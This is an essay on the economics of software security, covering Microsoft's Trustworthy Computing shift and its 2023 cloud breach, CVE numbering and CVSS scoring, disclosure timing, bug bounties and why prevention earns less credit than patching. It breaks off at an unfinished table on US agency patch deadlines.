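Investors could have punished unsafe vendors even if customers didn't. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested whether they did in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), using 147 announcements from 1999 to 2004. On average, a vendor's shares fell about 0.6% when news of a vulnerability came out. The loss was larger for small vendors, in competitive markets, and when the vendor had no patch ready.

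For a large company 0.6% is a lot of money, but not every flaw can have cost that much. Microsoft issued 72 security bulletins in 2002, and if each had permanently cost it 0.6%, it would have lost more than a third of its value that year. Telang and Wattal collected their cases from newspapers and from CERT, a centre that publishes security warnings, so their sample leans towards flaws that attracted attention. Investors apparently reacted to bad publicity, and a vendor could reduce the damage by having a patch ready.

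### Microsoft stops writing new code

By 2001 Microsoft dominated the market for PC operating systems. That July it learned of Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself). Code Red infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. The worm got in through a buffer overflow in IIS, Microsoft's web server. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September.

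On 15 January 2002 Gates sent all employees a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. He told them to put resolving security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. Gates praised Microsoft's patching and called its responsiveness "unmatched", but he wanted new approaches to design that would sharply reduce the number of flaws.

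Many observers were sceptical. The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made Gates's example of good work, a change to the email program Outlook, only after years of public humiliation. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quoted Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC as saying that Microsoft had patched whichever program was causing trouble without reconsidering the architecture behind it. The initiative was Microsoft's third on security in a year, but Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, gave it a better chance than the earlier two, partly because it came from the company's top executive.

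On 1 February a Microsoft executive announced that the company would write no new code for a month while engineers searched the old code for bugs, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide based on a New York Times report, puts the number of programmers at 7,000. Work on Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt" during the training, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"* says the company spent more than $200 million training over 13,000 Windows employees, or about $15,000 each.

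A company with close competitors could hardly have risked this. Microsoft could, because most of its customers were locked in and would still be there when the new version came out.

The worms continued in January 2003, when Slammer spread through SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, using a buffer overflow that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. During the Blaster outbreak that August, eWeek's *Windows Not Trustworthy* (2003) complained that Windows Server 2003, only four months old, already had a major flaw, and that the patch was buggy.

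### From a one-off review to a routine

In January 2004 Microsoft turned the emergency work into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe how it works:

- **Planning.** The product team gets an adviser from a central security team.
- **Design.** Engineers work out what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it and what would stop the attack. They also switch off features that few customers need.
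- **Coding.** Programmers use safer functions for handling text, run tools that scan the code for mistakes, and feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks.
- **Release.** The central security team carries out its own review before the product goes on sale.
- **Support.** Engineers study each reported vulnerability and may respond by improving the scanning tools or reviewing a whole subsystem.

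The process applied to any product that businesses would use, that handled personal data, or that connected to a network. Games for very young children, such as the "Magic School Bus" series, were exempt.

If the final review found a pattern of flaws, the team had to fix them and also improve its training or tools. Lipner and Howard also warned that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security", which is close to what Schell had told the Air Force in the 1970s. Still, most of these steps reduced mistakes but could not rule them out. Windows was still written largely in C and C++, so its programmers could still introduce memory-safety bugs, and the scanning tools did not catch them all.

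### Did it work?

Microsoft published its first comparisons in 2004 and gave a figure for a longer period the next year (Microsoft, 2005). The bulletins are the notices it issues with its patches.

| Product and measure | Period | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003, serious bulletins | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| The same two versions, vulnerabilities | First two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% |
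| SQL Server 2000, bulletins | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, bulletins | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 86% |

The 42% figure is probably the best guide to the improvement in Windows. It covers a longer period and counts vulnerabilities rather than bulletins, which can each cover several. The figures for SQL Server and Exchange compare each product before and after a major update, so some of the fall may be because outsiders had already found the easiest flaws.

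Critics objected that Microsoft had used different severity ratings for the two versions of Windows. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the older bulletins on the newer scale. Naraine's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (2005) reported that the number of bulletins across the whole company also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004.

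The web server improved most clearly. Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the Windows Server 2003 version in the first two years after its release, and Lipner and Howard note that the flaw was in a component that customers had to choose to install.

Nearly all these figures come from Microsoft, but David Litchfield, a security researcher at another company, reached a similar view of SQL Server. In Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006), he credits SQL Server's low number of flaws since 2002 to a process that feeds the lessons of each mistake back into development. He thought that Oracle, Microsoft's competitor in databases, was still "making the same basic mistakes". The two companies sold to similar customers under the same liability law, so Oracle could presumably have done the same work, but no worm on the scale of Slammer had spread through its database.

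### What changed Microsoft's calculation

Microsoft already had security expertise before 2002. Lipner and Howard say that it had set up a team to reduce vulnerabilities in Windows well before then. By 2002 it had still not become liable for its customers' losses, but several other things had changed.

The worms disrupted Microsoft's own work. During one outbreak it had to bus engineers, many of them working on the next version of Windows, to its call centre to help customers clean their machines, according to a company history quoted by Route Fifty. Bugs in old code were therefore delaying new features, which partly reversed the usual trade-off between security and speed.

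Some customers could also leave. Michael Howard, one of the engineers behind the lifecycle, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Code Red and Nimda made some customers reconsider using Microsoft's web server. Moving a website to Apache, a free web server, was much easier than abandoning Windows on the desktop, which required a business to replace its programs and retrain its staff.

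Finally, Microsoft was about to enter a new market where it still had to win customers, and the worms had made its security record visible to them. Its .NET strategy depended on programs that exchanged data over the internet, and Gates warned in the memo that people would not be willing or able to use these programs without security. Flaws in one product would also damage customers' opinion of the whole company.

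Microsoft added security after it became dominant, as Anderson and Moore predict a vendor will, but it had dominated PC software for years before the memo. It acted in 2002 because of the worms. The worms also gave customers some of the information that buyers in a lemons market lack, since they could see which company's products had failed.

### The 2023 break-in

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They forged login tokens with a signing key they had stolen from Microsoft.

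The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that the break-in was preventable. The hackers used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage and did not prioritize an automatic system. A separate flaw let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, also open business and government accounts. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the board finished its work.

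The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It quoted the 2002 memo, said that the company had "drifted away from this ethos", and suggested that managers give new cloud features lower priority than security improvements until the improvements were substantially complete. The same hackers had attacked login systems in 2009 and 2011, and the board found that every other major cloud provider had since worked to design its systems against such attacks. Those companies faced much the same market pressures as Microsoft, so the market alone can't explain why it fell behind. One of them, Google, had been among the victims in 2009 and had borne the consequences itself.

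The State Department discovered the break-in because it had bought an expensive licence that included a log of who had opened which emails, which cheaper licences lacked. Anderson noted in 2001 that vendors often sell one program at several prices and disable features in the cheaper versions. He compared this with nineteenth-century railways that left third-class carriages without roofs so that richer passengers would pay for second class. Microsoft included more logging in its standard products only after criticism from CISA and Congress, according to vtrandy's *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Part 2/4)*.

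Microsoft had announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024, a month after the board published its review, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, including new features. The company also tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. That September it reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme. It also said its login systems now used specialised hardware to create, store and replace signing keys automatically. By April 2025 it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts to better-isolated machines.

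Automatic replacement prevents a whole type of failure because nobody has to remember to retire an old key. However, these reports come from Microsoft itself, and the board could not follow up on them because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Nadella's instruction was also nearly the same as the one Gates had given 22 years earlier. Microsoft gave security less priority once the worms were in the past, and it could do so again.

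### Did customers get what they wanted?

Customers may have preferred cheap software now to safer software later, in which case the market did not fail. That was often a sensible choice for the owner of a home computer in 1995, who got useful programs sooner. Many of these computers rarely went online, so their owners lost little from a buffer overflow that attackers could rarely reach.

*Sell First, Fix Later* gives this view some support. In its two-firm model, customers get more value from the product released early with more bugs, because they can use it sooner and the vendor looks after it better. Microsoft's change of course also suggests that the market could respond. Once large customers began to worry about worms, the company reorganised its biggest product within months.

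But buyers can only accept a risk knowingly if they have some idea how large it is, and often even the vendor didn't know. Kusnetzky said in 2002 that Microsoft's users had been complaining loudly about security for quite some time, so they don't seem to have been content, although complaining is easier than paying for something better. Buyers also didn't take into account the harm to strangers when deciding what they wanted.

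A choice that was reasonable in 1995 also became hard to reverse. By 2001 many of the same customers were online all day and had years of files and training tied to Windows, so staying with it is weak evidence that they were satisfied with its security. The web server is a better test because it was easier to replace, and some customers did start looking for alternatives.

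## What did public vulnerability lists and bug bounties reward?

Buyers who could not inspect a vendor's code could at least see which flaws outsiders had found in it and how long the patches took. From the late 1990s, researchers, vendors and governments built a system to produce that information. Each bug got its own number and severity score, and often its own payment. The system made vendors patch faster, but it offered very little to anyone who prevented bugs before they could be found.

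### A dozen names for one flaw

In the 1990s each security company kept its own list of flaws, with its own names for them. One well-known flaw in phf, a small web program for looking people up in a phone book, let outsiders run commands on the server. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names a dozen organisations used for this flaw in 1998. IBM called it "ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1", and the mailing list Bugtraq called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". An administrator whose scanner reported one of these names had to work out which patch went with it.

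MITRE, the non-profit organisation that created CVE, had trouble combining security tools from several companies on its own network. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of NFS, a system for sharing files between computers. One scanner had 13 tests for NFS problems, a second company's database returned 20 entries, and a third returned four, so nobody could tell how many flaws there were. Matching *n* databases to one another in pairs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 translations, which is 45 for ten databases. Matching each of the ten to one common list takes only ten translations.

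Mann and Christey proposed a list that gave each flaw only a unique name and a short description. They considered sorting the flaws by type but put this off because specialists did not agree on the types and administrators needed the list immediately. They pointed out that chemists had also listed the elements before classifying them. Lavoisier and colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in the periodic table.

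They also had to decide how much one entry should cover. They chose a level narrower than "buffer overflow" but broader than a single fault in a single program, because existing security tools worked at roughly that level. A list of classes would have been very short, with "maybe 10 unique vulnerability types" around the time CVE began (MITRE slides, 2015), and useless to an administrator trying to find the right patch. MITRE launched CVE in September 1999 with 321 entries.

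### From number to deadline

More than 530 organisations can now assign CVE numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Many are software vendors, which usually get the first chance to number flaws in their own products.

Similar bugs may share a CVE number or get one each, depending on the counting rules, which have changed. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the older practice. Flaws of the same type in the same version of a product shared one number, so a researcher who published five such flaws within a day got one number for all five. Mainly to let staff issue numbers faster, the paper proposed asking instead whether the vendor could fix each flaw independently. Under the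 CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign numbers are now supposed to consider this question.

Ten database queries open to SQL injection might once have shared a single number on the vulnerability list. Today each can get its own, because a programmer can fix any one of them without fixing the others. The number of entries is therefore close to a count of patches. A flaw that a vendor removes before anyone finds it gets no entry, so a clean-up like Gaynor's would add almost nothing to the list.

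A numbered flaw usually also gets a severity score. The most common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System or CVSS, runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the score for most flaws is the sum of one figure for how easy the attack is and another for how much damage it does. Suppose a stranger can use an SQL injection flaw over the internet, without a login or any help from a user, to read, change and delete everything in the database:

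```
Ease of attack:  8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85  =  3.89
Damage:          6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44)   =  5.87
Score:           9.76, rounded up to 9.8 ("critical")
```

The four multipliers in the first line mean that the attack works over a network, needs no special conditions, needs no login and needs no action by a user. If the attacker needs an ordinary user's login, the third multiplier falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops from 9.8 to 8.8, which is rated "high". The calculation doesn't include the number of similar flaws in the product, so each report of a 9.8 flaw gets the same score whether the vendor has one such flaw or 500.

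The vendor then publishes the patch with a notice called an advisory. Most customers decide for themselves how soon to install the patch, but US federal agencies have deadlines. When CISA set up its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2021, it ordered agencies to patch the listed flaws by fixed dates, although SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that it did not penalise those that missed them. In June 2026 CISA replaced its earlier orders with a directive that no longer requires agencies to rank flaws by CVSS score, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains. The deadline now depends on four facts about the flaw and the computer it is on. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, including these:

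| Have attackers used the flaw? | Can strangers reach the computer? | Can attackers automate the attack? | How much control do they gain? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

This is a better guide to what to patch first than a severity score alone. But the directive sets deadlines only for the agency that runs the software, not for the vendor that wrote it. An agency could meet every deadline for years while the same vendor kept supplying it with software that had new flaws of the same class.

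### Does publicity make vendors patch faster?

A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the vendor, the public or both. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately and waits while it prepares a patch, and the two then publish at about the same time. The wait usually has a limit, because without a publication deadline the vendor could ignore the report. In 2000 the warning centre CERT adopted a standard limit of 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, has used 90 days since 2014.

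In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day would take 100 days on average, but only 40 if that chance rose to 2.5%.

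However, researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish early. They may publish a flaw because attackers are already using it, and the vendor would hurry to fix such a flaw anyway. The study found consistent results in a second data set, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Still, the effect is large, and it makes sense that vendors act once customers can see the problem.

The pressure from public disclosure applied only to the published flaw. Coordinated disclosure weakened that pressure because the flaw was announced together with its patch. Until then, customers were better protected from attackers, but they could not take precautions against a flaw they had not heard of.

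### Paid by the bug

Netscape offered one of the first bug bounties in October 1995. It promised users cash for reporting serious security flaws in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser, and company merchandise for lesser ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started a bounty in 2004, and Google followed in 2010. Companies that cannot attract enough researchers on their own can now use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which find researchers, protect them from legal threats and sort their reports.

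A bounty normally goes only to the first person who submits a valid report of a flaw, however much work others put into finding it. If a bounty is $2,000, the flaw takes 40 hours to find, and the researcher has an even chance of reporting it first, the expected payment is $1,000, or $25 an hour. Vasek and Castellucci, in *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches*, write that researchers may also have to fill in forms, sign a confidentiality agreement and exchange many emails before they are paid.

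Suppose a researcher discovers that a company builds its database queries by hand and finds ten that are open to SQL injection. Ten separate reports could earn $20,000. Sending every query through one safe function could prevent all ten flaws and perhaps hundreds more, but most bounty programmes don't pay for advice. If the company took that advice, the researcher would also have fewer flaws to find there next year.

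Many bounty programmes pay only once for several reports with the same underlying cause. This keeps the company from paying repeatedly for one mistake, but a researcher who suggests the general fix still earns nothing extra. Researchers can also get round the rule by sending the reports months apart or describing the flaws as unrelated.

Brokers also buy working attacks and sell them on, sometimes to governments. Castellucci's colleagues once overheard a man in a bar boasting that he would sell a flaw in Apple's software to GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, for "half a million". Castellucci worked out the flaw from what they had heard and had someone report it to Apple anonymously. Other finders have kept flaws secret to use in hacking contests or paid security tests. The investment firm Muddy Waters bet against the shares of a medical device company, then released information about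 bugs in its products. All of them profit from individual flaws that still work, and a fix for a whole class of flaws would make their entire stock of flaws worthless.

### What the vendor gains from a bounty

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models how a software vendor decides when to release a program and what bounties to pay for severe and lesser flaws. After the release, ethical and malicious hackers race to find the severe flaws, and only the first to find a flaw benefits from it. A higher bounty makes ethical hackers work harder, so they find more of the severe flaws first, but it also costs the vendor more.

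In the model, a bounty always raises the vendor's expected profit when the conditions for one are right. Part of the gain comes from catching flaws that criminals would otherwise have found first. The vendor also gains control over how flaws are disclosed, because it pays only researchers who report privately and follow its rules. Since it pays for results instead of hours, a month in which nobody finds anything costs it little.

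A simplified example with invented figures shows how this affects the decision to release. Suppose a program has one severe flaw, which will cost the vendor $5 million if criminals find it first. Without a bounty, there is a 40% chance that they will. A $100,000 bounty reduces that chance to 25%, and in the other 75% of cases the vendor pays the bounty.

| | Without a bounty | With a bounty |
|---|---|---|
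| Expected loss to criminals | 40% of $5 million = $2 million | 25% of $5 million = $1.25 million |
| Expected bounty payment | nothing | 75% of $100,000 = $75,000 |
| Total expected cost | $2 million | $1.325 million |

The bounty saves the vendor $675,000. But suppose the vendor could have removed the flaw before release, at a cost of $1.5 million in extra work and delayed sales. Without a bounty it would do so, because leaving the flaw in would cost $2 million. With the bounty, leaving the flaw in would cost only $1.325 million, so the vendor would release the program immediately. That decision leaves customers with a 25% chance of suffering losses of their own, which the table doesn't include.

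This matches the paper's result that a vendor with a bounty programme releases earlier than it would without one. Gal-Or and colleagues call this a feature of their basic model that may not hold for a company that is slow to check reports or deliver patches, and they advise managers to use bounties alongside careful development rather than in place of it. The model doesn't include class-level fixes, but the same reasoning should apply to them, because a bounty makes each remaining flaw less costly to the vendor and so reduces what the vendor gains by preventing it.

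### The few prizes for prevention

Some companies did pay outsiders for defences. In 2011 Microsoft announced the BlueHat Prize, with a top award of $200,000 for a new way to stop attackers from exploiting memory-safety bugs. Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student at Columbia University, won it in 2012 with kBouncer, a tool for detecting attacks built from fragments of a program's own code. Microsoft added techniques from another winning entry, Ivan Fratric's ROPGuard, to a free security tool. In 2013 it started a permanent programme that paid up to $100,000 for a new way to bypass Windows's defences and up to $50,000 for an idea that would block such a bypass.

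These payments were far larger than most bounties, and each rewarded work that could affect thousands of bugs. But the winning designs made bugs harder to exploit without removing them from the code. By 2014 academic researchers had published ways to bypass both kBouncer and ROPGuard.

Google's patch rewards, announced in October 2013, came closer to paying for fixes that addressed whole classes of bugs. Google offered between $500 and $3,133.70 for changes that made important open-source programs safer and went beyond repairing a known bug. Its examples included cleaning up a program's risky text-handling calls and splitting a program into parts with fewer privileges. Google later raised the maximum reward.

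Such programmes probably stayed rare because a defence is much harder to judge than a flaw. A company can usually test a reported flaw in a few hours by trying the attack. To value a defence, it has to estimate how many future bugs the defence will stop, how much it will slow the program down and which other software it will break. Outsiders can also look for flaws in a closed program without its source code, but they would need the code to rewrite its database library. Google's rewards avoided the problem of access because they covered open-source programs, to which anyone can propose changes.

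### Nobody can count classes without counting bugs

Critics of patching bugs one at a time get most of their evidence from the list of individual bugs. CISA could measure how often the same types of flaw return only because each flaw had a number and a recorded type. Without shared numbers, such a count could have included the same phf flaw twelve times.

CWE, the list of weakness types, also grew out of CVE, much as Mann and Christey had hoped. In 2005 Christey sorted more than 1,500 real examples, identified by their CVE numbers, into about 290 types. MITRE used this work as a starting point for CWE and released the first draft in 2006, about seven years after the CVE list began.

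Bounties also have a good defence. A company can't remove a class of bugs overnight, and in the meantime its customers are safer if an ethical researcher finds the next flaw before a criminal does. A company can also learn from outsiders' reports which classes it has failed to prevent, as Microsoft did after 2004. The reports contained the information vendors needed to fix whole classes of bugs, but neither public lists nor bounties gave vendors much reason to do so.

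### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

Bounty programmes depended on reports taking some effort to produce. AI tools removed much of that effort, but recipients still had to check each report. If a check takes an hour, a maintainer spends five hours per real flaw when one report in five is real, and 20 hours when only one in 20 is.

The project behind curl, an open-source data transfer program that runs on an enormous number of devices, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than one in twenty of the reports it received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. The project continued to accept reports without paying for them, so finders could still earn public credit and a CVE number.

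Ending the payments removes a reason to send in worthless reports, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to spend a week on curl. Gal-Or and colleagues expect AI to shorten the time needed to write a patch while adding to the work of checking reports, so the overall effect depends on how well a company handles both.

### A list under strain

In April 2025 MITRE warned that the US government's funding for CVE would soon run out. CISA extended the contract within hours and later blamed the delay on a broad review of contracts. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that the extension was for 11 months. In the meantime, members of the CVE board had announced a non-profit that could take over the list, as Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) reports. The list kept running, but vendors and governments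 around the world had learned how much it depended on one American contract.

The US National Vulnerability Database had a different problem, because its analysts could not keep up with new entries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database, which takes in every CVE entry. The analysts used to add details to each entry, such as a severity score, the affected products and the CWE type. NIST (2026) reports that the number of new entries rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that the number in the first three months of 2026 was nearly a third higher than a year earlier. The analysts still fell behind in 2025, even though they completed almost 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year.

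Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized adding details to its vulnerability database for flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical, according to VPNCentral's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*. Other entries stay in the database without those details unless someone asks for them and NIST has time. NIST also set aside the unfinished entries from before March 2026.

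NIST's priority groups are sensible for deciding what to patch, but they could make classes of flaw harder to count. Vendors and others who assign CVE numbers can record the CWE type themselves, but a vendor has little reason to be careful with a label that shows it has repeated a mistake. If nobody else records the type, a flaw outside the priority groups may never get one, and the statistics will lean towards software that the US government uses.

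In June 2026 Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give CVE a basis in law, under CISA. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member, explains the details in an article for the security company runZero (2026). CISA and NIST would have to write a ten-year plan to make vulnerability records more complete, accurate and timely. Complete records of each flaw's type would make it much easier to see which vendors keep repeating which mistakes. The amendment would also create a board of at most 15 members, replacing the current board of 21 full members and three liaisons, and let CVE carry unspent money over to the next year.

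Beardsley sees a risk that other countries will start their own numbering systems if CVE becomes an official part of the US government, which would bring back the confusion of 1998. CISA supports a legal basis for CVE in principle but does not want Congress to prescribe how the programme works. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees CISA's part in it, cited a new pilot scheme that lets selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find with their own models. The scheme may need AI specialists among the programme's leaders, and strict rules about who can serve could make them harder to appoint.

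The House did not vote on the amendment. Government Executive reported in August that the Rules Committee had not selected it for debate. Beardsley had also noticed that the text contained little about how to handle the number of reports that AI now produces, and doubted that this could wait for a ten-year plan.

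## Why does preventing bugs earn less credit than fixing them?

Managers inside software companies could count only work on individual bugs, which was much the same limitation the public lists had. An engineer who patches a bug leaves a ticket, a changed line of code and often a CVE number, but there is no record of the bugs that never appeared because an engineer made them impossible to write.

The problem is older than software security. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman did more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why companies so rarely keep up improvement methods that work. Companies that seriously committed to total quality management, a set of methods for removing the causes of defects, did better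 than their competitors. Yet fewer than 10% of the thousand largest US companies had well-developed programmes.

### How firefighting crowds out prevention

In Repenning and Sterman's model, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, or how much it gets done per hour. Overtime raises output immediately, but only while it lasts. Time spent improving the process makes later hours more productive after a delay, which was a few months for machines in a simple workshop and could be several years for product development. Capability decays if nobody maintains it.

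A security team's capability includes the safe libraries, tests and scanning tools that keep bugs out of new code. Applied to such a team, the model produces a loop:

1. Bug reports arrive faster than the team can fix them.
2. The manager moves people from the libraries and tools to patching.
3. The team closes more bugs that month. Nothing gets worse yet, because the existing tools still work.
4. Months later the tools are out of date and more bugs get through. Reports rise again, and the manager moves more people to patching.

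Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The same loop can also help a company, since a team with fewer emergencies has more time to prevent the next ones. Managers in the successful companies often reserved the time they had saved for further improvement, but most of the companies in the study fell into the trap.

Managers tend to learn the wrong lesson from the loop. Suppose a manager needs six more hours of work per person each week and pressures the staff. Each employee finds two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours of extra output, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of the pressure threefold. When output falls months later, the manager sees more pressure as the obvious answer.

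Promotions reinforce the habit. One project leader, who had risen by rescuing troubled projects, told Repenning and Sterman that the company's culture "rewards the heroes". Managers with that background are likely to favour people like themselves. Another company tried to build a library of reusable designs and software, which is close to what Gaynor's team did with its single query function. Engineers finished their own projects sooner if they didn't stop to add their work to the library, so the company never got the reuse it wanted.

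### A team of ten

Suppose ten engineers fix 100 bugs a quarter, ten each, and receive 100 new bug reports a quarter, 60 of them for SQL injection flaws. Four of the engineers could spend two quarters moving every database query to one safe function. During that time, the other six would fix 60 bugs a quarter, including all 40 of the other kinds but only 20 of the injection flaws, so 40 injection flaws from each quarter would have to wait.

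| Quarter | New reports | Bugs closed | Waiting at the end | Engineers free for other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| 3, when the fix goes live | 40 | 120 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 and later | 40 | 40 | 0 | 6 |

The class-level fix takes four engineers two quarters. When it goes live, it closes the 80 waiting bugs, which would have taken the same amount of work to fix one at a time. After that, six engineers are free for other work.

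For the first six months, however, the manager sees 40% fewer bugs closed and a growing backlog. If the manager cancels the project just before it is finished, the team has 80 bugs waiting and 100 more arriving each quarter. Ten engineers can close only 100 a quarter, so the backlog never shrinks. Repenning and Sterman describe managers who similarly see no improvement, decide that the method doesn't work and look for another.

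The manager's worry is reasonable. Customers are exposed to known flaws for up to six months. If injection flaws were only 10 of the 100 reports, the fix would close 20 of the 80 waiting bugs. The team would then need another six quarters to clear the rest.

Software security also has a difficulty that factories don't, because a team that prevents bugs has fewer left to fix. A factory that improves its process eventually makes more goods, so its managers can see the gain. But after one very good quarter, the team of ten closes 40 bugs a quarter instead of 100, and anyone who judges it by bugs closed will think it has become less than half as productive.

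Repenning and Sterman relied on interviews, company records and a simulation of a hypothetical process. They did not measure how often software companies fall into the trap, so the loop is a plausible but untested explanation of what happens in security teams.

### What voters reward

Political scientists have measured a similar effect in elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the presidential vote in nearly every US county from 1988 to 2004. The spending included both relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

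When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. The $15 is an average for projects the government had chosen to fund, so additional projects might save less per dollar.

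Part of this result doesn't transfer to software. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. A patch goes to every customer, so it is more like clearing debris than like a payment to one person. An engineering manager can also find out about preventive work by asking ten people what they have been doing, whereas a voter judges a president on hundreds of issues at once. But the study does show that prevention can be worth many times its cost and still bring no reward to the people who pay for it.

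Voters may also value prevention more than the election results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024) found in two national surveys that large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even at the expense of relief or other programmes. They also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. They suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. If the same is true of managers and software buyers, better ways to measure prevention could change what they reward.

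### Measures that punish looking

Common security metrics include the share of known bugs a company has closed, the average number of days it takes to patch them and the number of CVEs in its products. Searching its own code for bugs can make a company look worse on all three.

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar products. Each receives 50 bug reports from outsiders in a year and patches every one in 20 days. B also searches its released code and finds 50 more bugs. These are harder to fix and take 80 days each, and B has patched 30 by the end of the year. Both companies publish a CVE with each patch.

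| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known bugs closed | 100% | 80% |
| Average days to patch | 20 | 42.5 |
| CVEs published | 50 | 80 |

Company A looks better on every measure, even though Company B has removed 30 flaws of a kind that A may still be selling. The average time to patch is especially misleading because it counts only the days after someone finds the bug. If a flaw sat in the product for ten years before anyone noticed it and was patched 20 days later, it counts as 20 days.

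Counting closed bugs would favour B, 80 to 50, but the same count made the team of ten look lazy. Such counts can also encourage narrow fixes. In 2021, Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero suggested that security teams with little time and flawed incentives check only the exact bug reported (Schneier, 2021, *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities*). A reader of Schneier's essay, writing as Rj, described programmers whose employers rate them on how many tickets they close. These programmers have a reason to leave similar bugs alone, because each will be an easy ticket once somebody reports it. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive is easy to understand.

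CVE counts have another weakness as a measure of danger. According to CISA's 2021 directive *BOD 22-01*, the number of new CVEs was growing partly because researchers were looking harder for them, and attackers were known to have used fewer than 4% of all CVEs.

### Deadlines for US agencies

The US government made days to patch a binding measure for its civilian agencies. It has changed the rules several times:

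| Directive | Flaws covered | Default deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
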